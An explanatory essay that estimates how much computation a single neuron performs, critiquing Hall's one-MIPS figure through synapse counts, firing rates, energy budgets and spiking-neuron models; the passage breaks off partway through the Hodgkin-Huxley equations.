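# How much computing a single neuron does, and whether human-level AI needs neuron-level simulation

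## What a neuron does and how computing is counted

Neurons are the cells that carry most of the brain's fast signalling, and an adult human brain has about 86 billion of them. For decades, people who compare brains with computers have tried to estimate how much computing a single neuron does. Multiplying that number by 86 billion gives an estimate of how powerful a computer would have to be to keep up with a brain. In 2008 the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall estimated that one neuron does the equivalent of about a million instructions per second. Judging such a figure requires a little biology, some computer arithmetic, and a decision about what the figure is for.

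### One signal, step by step

The textbook account of a neuron has few parts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) treats this account as basically settled science, though little else in this subject is settled.

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive most of its inputs, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries its output away. The far end of the axon splits into many branches. Each branch ends at a synapse, a junction where a very narrow gap separates it from the next cell. A single neuron has thousands of synapses.

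Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, and this difference produces a voltage across the membrane. If the voltage reaches a certain threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the terminals, where it lets in calcium. The calcium can cause small sacs of chemicals called neurotransmitters to merge with the membrane and empty into the gap between the terminal and the next cell. The neurotransmitters drift across and bind to receptors on the next cell, which opens channels there and shifts that cell's voltage a little. An excitatory synapse pushes the voltage towards the threshold, and an inhibitory one pushes it away.

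Neuroscientists call the expected size of that shift the synaptic weight. Suppose a cell fires when its voltage has risen 15 millivolts above rest, and each of its excitatory synapses has a weight of half a millivolt. Thirty spikes arriving together will make it fire, but thirty spread evenly over a second will not, because the voltage leaks back towards rest within milliseconds of each one. So whether the cell fires depends on how many spikes arrive, through which synapses, and how close together.

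Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of the software for this kind of work, put the same story into a mathematical form with two parts. Between spikes, the state of the neuron changes smoothly according to a differential equation, which covers the leak. When a spike arrives at synapse number *i*, the state jumps. In the simplest models the jump is one addition:

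V ← V + wᵢ

Here V is the voltage and wᵢ is the weight of that synapse. When V reaches the threshold, the model neuron emits a spike and V drops to a reset value.

Real neurons are more complicated than this. A spike does not always release transmitter, and at some release sites the chance that it does is below one in ten. Weights change with experience, dendrites may do some processing before a signal reaches the cell body, and cells also exchange chemical signals that bypass synapses. Any of these could increase the computing a faithful model needs. No one can yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, so no one has seen the complete pattern of inputs to which a neuron in a living brain responds. Claims about what a neuron computes therefore rely heavily on models.

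### The artificial unit

The units of artificial neural networks, on which current AI systems run, descend from a model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Their unit added up its weighted inputs and put out a 1 if the sum exceeded a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. Its modern successors put out a graded number:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and f is a simple non-linear function. A common choice for f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without f, a stack of many layers would be mathematically the same as a single weighted sum.

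The basic artificial neuron takes in a set of numbers, puts out one number, and keeps nothing for the next calculation. Unlike a biological neuron, it has no voltage that builds up and leaks away. It clearly resembles the biological cell, but Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in their 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation for the Future of Humanity Institute, call its link to real biology "somewhat tenuous", while granting that the abstraction has been very fruitful.

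This difference affects how operations are counted. An input x is usually taken to represent a firing rate, the average number of spikes over some stretch of time. Each input requires two operations, one multiplication by the weight and one addition to the sum, so a unit with 1,000 inputs needs about 2,000 operations every time it runs. A spike is either present or absent, so the model neuron only has to add the weight when one arrives. Carlsmith points out that it takes several spikes to convey a rate, so the artificial unit probably uses fewer than two operations for each spike its input represents.

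### Instructions and arithmetic

MIPS stands for million instructions per second. An instruction is one step in a processor's program, such as adding two numbers, comparing two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. One MIPS is roughly the speed of the VAX-11/780, a 1977 minicomputer.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does per second. The V100, a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020, can do up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

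There is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s. Most instructions do no floating-point arithmetic. In the instruction mix that Jack Gibson of IBM drew up in 1959, mainly from scientific programs, loading and storing made up 31% and floating-point arithmetic about 12%. Early machines could need several instructions for a single floating-point operation, while later processors can complete several operations in one clock cycle. Sandberg and Bostrom compared the two measures across historical computers and found that they rise together, with a correlation of 0.79 between their logarithms, but that the ratio between them varied by a factor of at least a hundred. An estimate of a neuron's computing in MIPS and another in FLOP/s can therefore differ by a factor of ten without contradicting each other.

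FLOPs also vary in precision. The standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, which are far more precise than a synapse seems to need. Most of the estimates Carlsmith collects for the information in a synaptic weight are a few bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

### Time steps and events

A digital computer recomputes the state of a neuron model at chosen moments because it cannot follow a voltage continuously. The choice of moments can change the computing needed to simulate the same neuron by a factor of a thousand.

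A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second (1 Hz) receives 1,000 synaptic events per second. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives performs 1,000 updates per second. If the program instead updates every synapse at every one-millisecond time step, it performs 1,000 synapses × 1,000 steps = 1,000,000 updates per second, and in 999 out of every 1,000 of them no spike has arrived.

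Brette and colleagues call programs that update all neurons at every tick of a clock "clock-driven", and programs that update a neuron only when it receives or emits a spike "event-driven". In practice many simulators mix the two, with the neuron's own voltage on the clock and its synapses on events. For one neuron in such a scheme, their cost formula comes down to

cost per second = c_U / dt + c_P × F × p

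where dt is the time step, F the average firing rate, p the number of synapses, c_U the cost of updating the neuron once and c_P the cost of handling one arriving spike. With 10,000 synapses, a rate of 1 Hz and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, both terms come to 10,000 operations of their kind per second. One update of the neuron usually costs more than one arriving spike, so in this case most of the computing goes into keeping a single voltage up to date, even though the cell has 10,000 synapses. A step of 0.1 milliseconds is not exotic, either: it is the typical setting in NEST, a widely used simulator.

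The effect of each spike takes time to fade, but the program can still ignore a synapse between spikes if the effects of all the synapses decay at the same proportional rate. If the effect gᵢ of each synapse follows τ dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ, then the sum g of all the effects follows the same equation, τ dg/dt = −g. The program can therefore store only the sum, instead of thousands of separate variables, and add wᵢ to it whenever a spike arrives at synapse *i*. The result is exactly the same as tracking every synapse separately. This method fails where the response is not linear, for example at synapses that saturate, or at those with NMDA receptors, a common type whose effect depends on the voltage of the receiving cell.

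That exception matters in the debate over totals. Carlsmith assumes, for simple models, that a synapse requires no computation when it receives no spike, and says his compute estimates could rise by a few orders of magnitude if that assumption is wrong. Several of the experts he consulted or cites routinely count computation at every time step.

Fully event-driven simulation, which updates even the neuron's voltage only when a spike arrives, saves computing mainly for cells with few or quiet inputs. For simple models, a formula gives the exact voltage after any quiet interval, so the program can skip the interval. But a neuron with 10,000 synapses at 1 Hz receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, which is no longer than the usual time step. Event-driven and time-stepped simulation are then about equally fast, according to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap.

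### Memory and the movement of data

Besides doing arithmetic, the computer has to store the weights and fetch each one when its spike arrives. For a network of simple spiking neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes per connection, so a neuron with 10,000 synapses takes up 80 kilobytes. A program that reads all of it every millisecond moves 80 megabytes per second. If each synapse receives one spike per second, reading only the synapses where a spike has arrived reduces that to 80 kilobytes per second.

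Even the smaller flow causes trouble. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* by measuring where NEST spends its time. Processors are fast when the next piece of data lies close to the last one, because they keep a small stock of nearby data in a quick-access cache. The cache helps little with spikes, which come at irregular moments and each concern thousands of synapses scattered over the machine's memory, so the program reads from practically random addresses. Delivering spikes to their targets took most of the running time in tests on up to 512 parallel processes, and on larger runs communication between the machines took a growing share. The team cut the running time by up to half without changing the model's neurons or synapses, by reorganising the code, partly so that the processor requests data before it needs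 them.

A FLOP/s figure for a neuron thus measures only the arithmetic. Carlsmith explicitly assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, and he warns that his estimates do not show which actual computers could match a brain.

### Three questions, and a bridge

People who ask how much computing a neuron does may mean different things. They may want to know how much computing it takes to simulate the cell, including its voltage, its synapses and perhaps its dendrites, or how much it takes to do the cell's job by any method. They may also be asking whether a machine with human-level abilities needs to do either.

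Simulating a device can take far more computing than doing its job. One could simulate a pocket calculator by tracking the voltage at every transistor, which would take many thousands of operations for each sum, but adding the two numbers directly takes only one. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, makes a similar point: counting the mechanisms in a human-built computer may overstate what it can do. He lists this among the reasons why the brain's requirements could be lower than a count of its mechanisms suggests. Whether neurons resemble transistors in this respect is an open question. If most of what goes on in the cell matters to its output, there may be no way to do its job with much less computing.

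Carlsmith aims to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform, where a task means turning certain inputs into certain outputs. He explains the limits of such an estimate with an analogy. Someone wants to build a bridge over the local river and wonders whether she has enough bricks. The river already has one brick bridge, so she counts the bricks in it. If it contains 100,000, then 100,000 is enough. She still would not know the minimum, because a better design might need far fewer. She would also need a design, which in the case of the brain corresponds to software, and Carlsmith says that software may be very hard to create.

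For some tasks, the gap between the amount of computing that is enough and the minimum needed might be small. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the study, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and take up most of its resources. A count of the brain's operations would then also be evidence about the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and it seems hard to test without knowing what the relevant circuits do.

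"Equivalent" is a third notion, and an ambiguous one. Applied to brains, it might refer to the computing needed to perform the same tasks by any method, to perform them in a brain-like way, or to perform them with a system that engineers could actually find by training. These amounts can be very different. Calling a neuron equivalent to a one-MIPS computer means little unless we specify what a computer of that speed should be able to do in the neuron's place.

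## The one-MIPS estimate and the inputs it counts

Hall had a fairly definite job in mind. He posted his estimate in June 2008 to a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, and his words survive because another subscriber, Steve Richfield, quoted them in a reply. A neuron needs about 1 MIPS to do its work, Hall wrote, since it has 10,000 inputs on average and must process them at roughly 100 Hz. Written out, the sum is

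10,000 inputs × 100 times per second × 1 operation = 1,000,000 operations per second

Hall reckoned that one MIPS, or a million instructions per second, was the entire power of the KA10, a mainframe processor made by DEC. It had run all the classic AI programs up to SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that took typed instructions about a world of toy blocks. The machine cost six figures in 1970, and by 2008, he pointed out, a 50-cent microcontroller could match it. At one MIPS per neuron, his estimate of 30 billion neurons gives 3 × 10¹⁶ instructions per second for the whole brain, or $15 billion worth of microcontrollers.

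Hall thought a neuron does more than add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a smooth threshold. He asked readers to picture something like a very short film clip, a grid of 100 × 100 dots that lasts 10 milliseconds. He saw the neuron as an associative memory for a fairly large number of such clips, meaning that it retrieves what it has stored by matching content rather than by address. When the neuron receives a stored clip, or something close enough to one, it fires in a pattern that it has also stored.

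Richfield accepted that a neuron might have this sort of bandwidth, but thought that perhaps only 200 or so of its inputs are active at any one time. He suspected that clever programming could cut the computing by "an easy order of magnitude". He also suspected that a billion or so neurons could do the brain's job, though he admitted he had no idea how to connect or power them. With both savings, Hall's total falls from 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Richfield also warned that nobody knows enough about what neurons do to compute more than the exponent. Neither message gives a source for its numbers.

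The neuron count is the easiest input to check. The estimate uses 30 billion, about a third of the modern count of 86 billion for the whole brain. That is also too high for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) gives a range of 12 to 16 billion. With 86 billion neurons at 1 MIPS each, the total rises to 8.6 × 10¹⁶ instructions per second. This threefold difference matters little because the inputs to the single-neuron estimate are much less certain.

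### One operation per input

Hall never stated how many instructions one input takes. His figure of one million instructions per second implies one instruction per input. That is optimistic for an ordinary processor, which has to fetch the input's weight, add it to a running total and move on to the next input.

In *Re: Neuron Computational Requirements?*, a message to another mailing list, Ken Clements (2000) allowed ten instructions per input for a loop that scales, offsets and sums the inputs. He was thinking of the Purkinje cell, a very large neuron in the cerebellum with 100,000 inputs, so one pass would take a million instructions. A 1,000-MIPS machine could make 1,000 passes per second, about as fast as he thought the cell could fire. At ten instructions per input, Hall's neuron would need 10 MIPS.

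The computer engineer Steve Furber also allowed ten instructions and still arrived at one MIPS per neuron. *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (Furber, 2004) gives the brain about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ inputs each, and says a model of it would have to handle around 10¹⁶ connections per second. Ten instructions for each connection gives 10¹⁷ instructions per second, and dividing by 10¹¹ neurons gives a million per neuron. His total implies that each input is active about ten times a second, although he also wrote that neurons typically fire at a few tens of hertz. He and Hall agree partly by accident, because Hall multiplied 100 Hz by one instruction and Furber multiplied about 10 Hz by ten. Furber acknowledged that the processing power "can only be guessed".

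### What the 100 Hz refers to

The 100 Hz figure could be a firing rate, meaning that the average input delivers 100 spikes per second and the neuron receives a million synaptic events per second. It could also be an update rate, meaning that the neuron, or the program simulating it, processes all 10,000 inputs every 10 milliseconds whether or not any spikes have arrived. Both readings give a million operations per second, but only the first implies a particular level of brain activity.

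Hall's film clip makes more sense if 100 Hz is an update rate than if it is a firing rate. The grid has 10,000 dots, one for each input, and each clip lasts 10 milliseconds, so 100 clips fit in a second. A dot is presumably either lit or dark in each clip. If every input fired at 100 Hz, nearly every dot would be lit nearly all the time, and the clips would hardly differ. At 1 Hz, about 100 dots would be lit in any one clip. Richfield's 200 active inputs would correspond to an average of 2 Hz, if he meant the same 10-millisecond window.

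How often to update is a choice about how to build the program, so measured firing rates cannot refute an update rate. But Hall gave no argument for 10 milliseconds, and a step that long loses information about timing. Within one step, the program treats two spikes that arrive 1 millisecond apart the same as two that arrive 9 milliseconds apart, although in a leaky cell the second pair moves the voltage less. Checking 10,000 inputs at the finer steps that simulators use, 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, would take 10 or 100 million operations per second, while an event-driven program would skip the silent inputs. The estimate, read as an update rate, can therefore be far too low or far too high, depending on whether the program checks silent inputs and how often.

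The figure of a million operations is also somewhat at odds with the associative memory. If the neuron stored 100 clips separately and compared each incoming clip with all of them, it would need 100 comparisons × 10,000 dots × 100 clips per second, or 100 million operations per second. One operation per dot is enough only if all the stored clips share a single set of weights, so that one pass through the inputs tests for all of them at once. But recognition would then be a weighted sum and a threshold, which is close to the picture Hall rejected. He does not specify in his message which arrangement he meant, or how many clips he would count as a "fairly large number".

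### How many inputs a neuron has

Hall's figure of 10,000 inputs is better supported than his figure of 100 Hz. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses for the average neuron, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they can be seen only with an electron microscope, and they begin to decay soon after death.

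Estimates of the total number of synapses can easily be off by a factor of two, because published figures for synapses per neuron do not always make clear whether they count only inputs or both inputs and outputs. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result on the grounds that every synapse belongs to two cells. Halving is correct if the per-neuron figure includes both the synapses a cell receives and those it makes on other cells, but not if it covers only inputs, because each synapse is an input to one cell.

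For the cortex, 10,000 inputs is a reasonable average and may be low. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses figures of 700 million synapses and 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, or 17,500 synapses per neuron. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, by AI Impacts, quotes a direct count in the brains of five young men that found an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. Spread over 12 to 16 billion neurons, that is 10,000 to 14,000 each. Individual cells can have many more. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* (2022) gives about 30,000 for one pyramidal neuron, the most common type of cell in the cortex. The same article estimates that the whole cortex has about 100 trillion spines, the small outgrowths on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. That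 is only about 6,000 per neuron, so 30,000 must describe a large cell, not a typical one.

Most of the brain's neurons, however, lie outside the cortex and seem to have fewer inputs. Carlsmith cites an AI Impacts estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses in the whole brain. If 164 trillion are in the neocortex, the other 70 billion or so neurons share 16 to 156 trillion, or roughly 200 to 2,200 each. The average over all 86 billion neurons would be about 2,000 to 4,000. The subtraction is shaky because the two counts come from different brains and methods. Still, Hall went on to multiply by the number of neurons in the brain, so he needed an average over all of them, and 10,000 is probably a few times too high for that.

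### How often the inputs fire

Some neurons can fire at 100 Hz. Carlsmith cites recordings from slices of human cortex in which one fast-firing type reached a mean maximum of 338 Hz. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to recover after each spike, and AI Impacts estimates that this limits most neurons to a maximum somewhere between 250 and 1,000 Hz. But these are peak rates, and neurons in living animals usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second.

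Lennie estimated the average firing rate from the brain's energy supply. After every spike, the cell's pumps move ions back across the membrane, which uses ATP, the cell's fuel. He scaled up a detailed analysis of rat neurons to human size and found that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. A little over half of that goes to the currents the spike sets off at the receiving synapses, and a third to carrying the spike along about 100 millimetres of axon.

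He then worked out how much fuel is available. The human cortex burns enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute. Half of this goes to the ion pumps, and the pumps need 1.3 × 10²¹ just to hold the resting voltages of neurons and glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. That leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ per minute for spikes. Of the cost of one spike, 2.2 billion molecules fall to the pumps, and Lennie took the cortex to have 19 billion neurons:

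3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP per spike) ≈ 9 spikes per minute ≈ 0.16 per second

On this account, an average neuron in the cortex fires about once every six seconds. If it fired 13 times a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole body normally does. At 100 times a second, the cortex would use 79 times its normal energy, or about seven times what the whole body normally uses.

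The weak point is the subtraction, because the energy left over for spikes is a small difference between two much larger numbers, and modest errors in either one can change the result a lot. If the pumps take 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the sustainable rate drops to 0.02 Hz, and if they take 60% it rises to 0.30 Hz. The highest published glucose figure gives 0.51 Hz. Lennie also combined several assumptions that all lower the estimated energy per spike or raise the estimated energy available, such as thicker axons and dendrites, less reliable synapses and a larger share for the pumps, and got 0.94 Hz, which he regarded as an extreme case. The errors would have to be much larger, and all in the same direction, to bring the average anywhere near Hall's 100 Hz.

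Firing rates vary across the cortex. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie calculated that the higher use would support an average rate of 0.8 Hz if the neurons were otherwise silent, or 5 Hz if they already fired at 3 Hz at rest. He thought the lower figure more likely.

AI Impacts extrapolates from Lennie's result to a firing rate of 0.29 Hz for the whole brain, and its best guess is 0.1 to 2 Hz. The extrapolation assumes that energy use is proportional to volume multiplied by firing rate. This is hard to reconcile with Lennie's energy budget, in which restoring the ions after spikes takes only 13% of the cortex's energy and most of the rest is used whether or not a neuron fires. The 0.29 Hz figure is better treated as a guess that the rest of the brain resembles the cortex.

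#### Recordings and the cells they miss

Electrode recordings tend to show higher firing rates than the energy budget allows. AI Impacts cites averages of 3 to 4 Hz in the visual areas of anaesthetised cats and 14 to 18 Hz in awake macaques. This is partly because experimenters have favoured active cells. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (2022), a review, describes how for decades they pushed a single metal electrode slowly through the cortex until it picked up vigorous spiking. Hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the tip, close enough to detect, so experimenters would not have needed to search if fast-firing cells were common. By one widely cited estimate, over 90% of cortical neurons fire so rarely that this kind of recording misses them.

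If nine in ten cells are nearly silent, the true average firing rate is about a tenth of the recorded one. AI Impacts makes this correction, which lowers the animal figures to 0.3–1.8 Hz. The correction is crude because the share of silent cells varies between regions, and some types, including Purkinje cells, are not silent at all.

Newer recordings from people give firing rates of a few hertz. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* (2024) reports a median rate of 2.0 Hz across 1,854 units (some single cells, some mixtures of several), recorded with electrodes deep in the brain while people navigated a virtual environment. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the median was 1.6 Hz, and the middle half of the units fell between 0.6 and 4.7 Hz. Katlowitz (2025) found means of 1.6 Hz in the hippocampus and 2.5 Hz in the temporal cortex, in recordings made during surgery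 to remove brain tissue.

The number of arriving spikes depends on the mean firing rate, so the median can be misleading here. Rates in the larger data set follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few very active cells pull the mean well above the median. A log-normal curve that fits the hippocampal figures has a mean of about 5 Hz, three times the median. Mixed units also inflate the figures, because they count spikes from several cells as if they came from one. A tenfold correction for silent cells reduces 5 Hz to 0.5 Hz, which is within the range Lennie's argument allows. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on a correction that nobody has measured directly for these human regions.

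Some modellers assume far more activity. *Emergent effects of synaptic connectivity* (2024) describes a large model of the human cortex and thalamus whose neurons average about 17 Hz when awake. The paper supports this rate by citing experiments with averages of 5 to 16, 15, and 20 to 50 Hz. It also notes that small changes to the strength of the model's synapses would give a different average, so the model itself is not evidence for 17 Hz. The experimental rates are believable for the cells recorded, but an average of 17 Hz over the whole cortex would be about a hundred times the rate that Lennie's energy budget can sustain. Carlsmith, who uses 0.1 to 1 Hz in his estimate, treats 10 Hz as possible but unlikely, because Lennie would have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

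### The sum with measured inputs

With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses and an average input firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, a neuron receives between 100 and 10,000 synaptic events per second. Hall's figure of one million is 100 to 10,000 times too high if it is read as a count of arriving spikes. Nearly all of the error comes from using a firing rate of 100 Hz.

Lennie's figures for a cortical neuron, 17,500 synapses at 0.16 Hz, give 2,800 events per second. Replacing 0.16 Hz with the uncorrected 5 Hz from the human recordings gives about 90,000. Even a pyramidal cell with 30,000 synapses, all receiving spikes at the cortical model's 17 Hz, would get only about half a million.

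At ten instructions per event, as Clements and Furber assumed, the top of the range would be 100,000 instructions per second, or 0.1 MIPS. This leaves out the instructions needed to update the neuron's own voltage, and it assumes that an arriving spike requires only a scaled addition. If voltage updates and more complex spike processing add enough instructions, Hall's figure could still be about right for a neuron, but not for the reason he gave.

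### Other estimates of the same form

Estimates like Hall's had been around for a long time. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. Carlsmith collects later versions, including ones by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996), Nick Bostrom (1998), the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). They use different units, and some start from synapses per neuron while others start from a total, but all can be reduced to the number of synapses times the rate of impulses.

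| Estimate | Synapses in the brain | Average rate (Hz) | Synaptic events per second | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ bits per second |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ operations per second, at 5 bits per signal |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second |
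| Furber, 2004 | 10¹⁵ | about 10 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ instructions per second |
| Hall, 2008 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ instructions per second (implied) |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | the same range, before costing each event |

The rates differ by a factor of up to 2,000, the synapse totals by a factor of 100, and the allowance for each event by no more than a factor of about ten. Some of these differences cancel out. Kurzweil's rate is 200 times Tegmark's, but he assumed a tenth as many synapses, so their event counts differ by only a factor of 20. If everyone had used 1 Hz, each count of events per second would equal the number of synapses, and Hall's would be 3 × 10¹⁴, inside Carlsmith's range.

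In 1989, Merkle also estimated the brain's computing from its energy use, and the result was a hint that the usual firing rates were too high. Sending an impulse along 1 millimetre of insulated axon takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and he allowed the brain 10 watts for useful signalling. The brain's impulses can then travel at most 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres per second in total. To convert distance into synapses, he used the fact that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds. That leaves time for at most 100 synapses, one after another, along a path of about 100 millimetres, or one per millimetre. The limit is therefore about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second, a fifth of what he got by counting synapses. With 10¹⁵ synapses, that is an average of 2 Hz per synapse. The spacing of synapses is a rough guess, but Merkle thought the limit was more likely too high than too low because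 he had left out several other uses of energy.

The totals in the table fall within a few orders of magnitude of each other, but Carlsmith warns against treating this as independent confirmation, because the estimates share one method. If that method is wrong, none of them is a good guide. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started from the job that the retina does and got a very different result. He estimated 1,000 MIPS for the retina's roughly 100 million neurons, or ten instructions per second for each neuron.

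## What it costs to simulate a neuron as a single point

Hall counted one instruction for each input and none for the neuron itself. Anyone who writes a simulation has to specify the computation for both. The simulations that need the least computation use point neurons, which leave out the cell's branches and add up all its inputs at a single spot with a single voltage.

### What one arriving spike costs

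Carlsmith's low figure for an arriving spike is a single addition, as in the simplest models, where each spike changes the voltage instantly. At a real synapse, channels open and close over several milliseconds, so the effect on the voltage builds up and then fades, which affects which spikes add together. Carlsmith quotes the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010), who treated this response as a 20-millisecond filter and allowed at least 40 FLOPs for it per spike.

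A point neuron can probably manage with far fewer. One common description of a response that builds up and fades is the difference between two exponentials:

g(t) = w (e^(−t/τ₁) − e^(−t/τ₂))

Here w is the synaptic weight, t is the time since the spike, τ₁ sets the slower decay and τ₂ the faster one. If all the synapses share these two time constants, the program can again store running totals for the whole cell, now two instead of one. This takes two additions per spike and three operations per step. With 10,000 spikes a second and a step of one millisecond, that is 23,000 FLOP/s, compared with 400,000 at Sarpeshkar's rate. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought modellers could summarise the time course easily or leave it out.

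The randomness of transmitter release probably adds little to the computation needed. The number of release sites that respond to a spike follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. A program can imitate one site by drawing a random number and comparing it with that site's probability of release. Paul Christiano thought that sampling from an approximation to the distribution would take little computation, and most network models leave the randomness out. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might manipulate this randomness in computationally complex ways, which a simple random draw would not capture.

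On precision, Carlsmith cites Bartol and colleagues (2015), who estimated that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. He also cites work suggesting that some synapses have only two strengths. The neuron's voltage seems to carry 6 or 7 bits, or around 100 distinguishable levels, because noise hides finer differences. An 8-bit number, which has 256 levels, would be enough for both. Lower precision doesn't change the number of operations, but each one takes less hardware and energy.

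Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOPs per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for unidentified complications. Measured inputs suggest that a neuron receives 100 to 10,000 spikes per second, so its synapses need between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s. The number of spikes and the FLOPs per spike are each uncertain by a factor of 100.

### Three models of the decision to fire

At the usual time steps, updating a neuron's voltage can take as much computation as handling all the arriving spikes, so the choice of neuron model greatly affects the total. Barak Pearlmutter, another of the experts Carlsmith consulted, however, expected the computation for determining when a neuron fires to be "in the noise", because synapses far outnumber neurons.

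*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compares eleven models by the FLOPs needed to simulate one millisecond. It assumes the simplest numerical method, Euler's, which multiplies each variable's rate of change by the time step and adds the result to the variable.

#### Leaky integrate-and-fire

The cheapest of the eleven is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R I
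if V ≥ θ, then V ← V_reset

V is the voltage, E is its resting value, I is the input current, and R is the resistance that converts current into voltage. The leak term, −(V − E), pulls the voltage back towards rest, faster the further away it is. The time constant τ sets the speed of the leak, and θ is the threshold. If the programmer combines the constants in advance, a one-millisecond step takes one multiplication, three additions or subtractions, and a comparison with the threshold, or about five operations.

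A model neuron might rest at −65 millivolts, have a threshold of −50 millivolts and leak with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady input raises its voltage by 1 millivolt per millisecond before leakage. When the voltage is 10 millivolts above rest, the leak cancels half of the input. The voltage reaches the threshold on the 28th one-millisecond step. The neuron then fires, resets to rest and fires again every 28 milliseconds for as long as the input lasts.

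Under a steady input, most excitatory cells in the cortex fire quickly at first and then slow down, which neuroscientists call spike-frequency adaptation. Izhikevich lists 20 such behaviours, including bursts of spikes, long delays before a first spike, and spikes that follow the end of an inhibitory input. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can produce very few of these behaviours because it has only one variable and a fixed threshold. Izhikevich calls this model "one of the worst models to use in simulations", except for proving mathematical results.

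#### The Izhikevich model

His own model, which he introduced in *Simple model of spiking neurons* (2003), adds a second variable and a squared term:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I
du/dt = a(bv − u)
if v ≥ 30, then v ← c and u ← u + d

Here v is the voltage, in millivolts, and I is the input. The first three terms hold the voltage steady near rest, but once it rises far enough, the v² term dominates and the voltage shoots up, starting a spike. The variable u represents slower currents that pull the voltage back down. The constant a sets how quickly u changes, b how strongly u follows the voltage, c the voltage right after a spike, and d how much each spike adds to u. The spike peaks at 30 millivolts. The threshold for starting a spike shifts with recent activity, as it does in real neurons.

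With settings that imitate the common excitatory cell (a = 0.02, b = 0.2, c = −65, d = 8) and a steady input of 10, the voltage starts at −65 millivolts, rises to −58, −50, −38 and −7 in successive milliseconds, and passes 30 on the fifth step. The spike resets the voltage to −65 and raises u by 8. On the next step, the voltage falls by 1.4 millivolts under the same input that first raised it by 7. The second spike therefore takes longer to arrive than the first, an effect called adaptation. Izhikevich counts 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond for the model and reports that suitable settings reproduce all 20 behaviours.

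#### Hodgkin-Huxley

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their model in 1952, based on the giant axon of the squid. They described the currents that produce the spike:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)
dm/dt = α_m(V) (1 − m) − β_m(V) m, with equations of the same form for h and n

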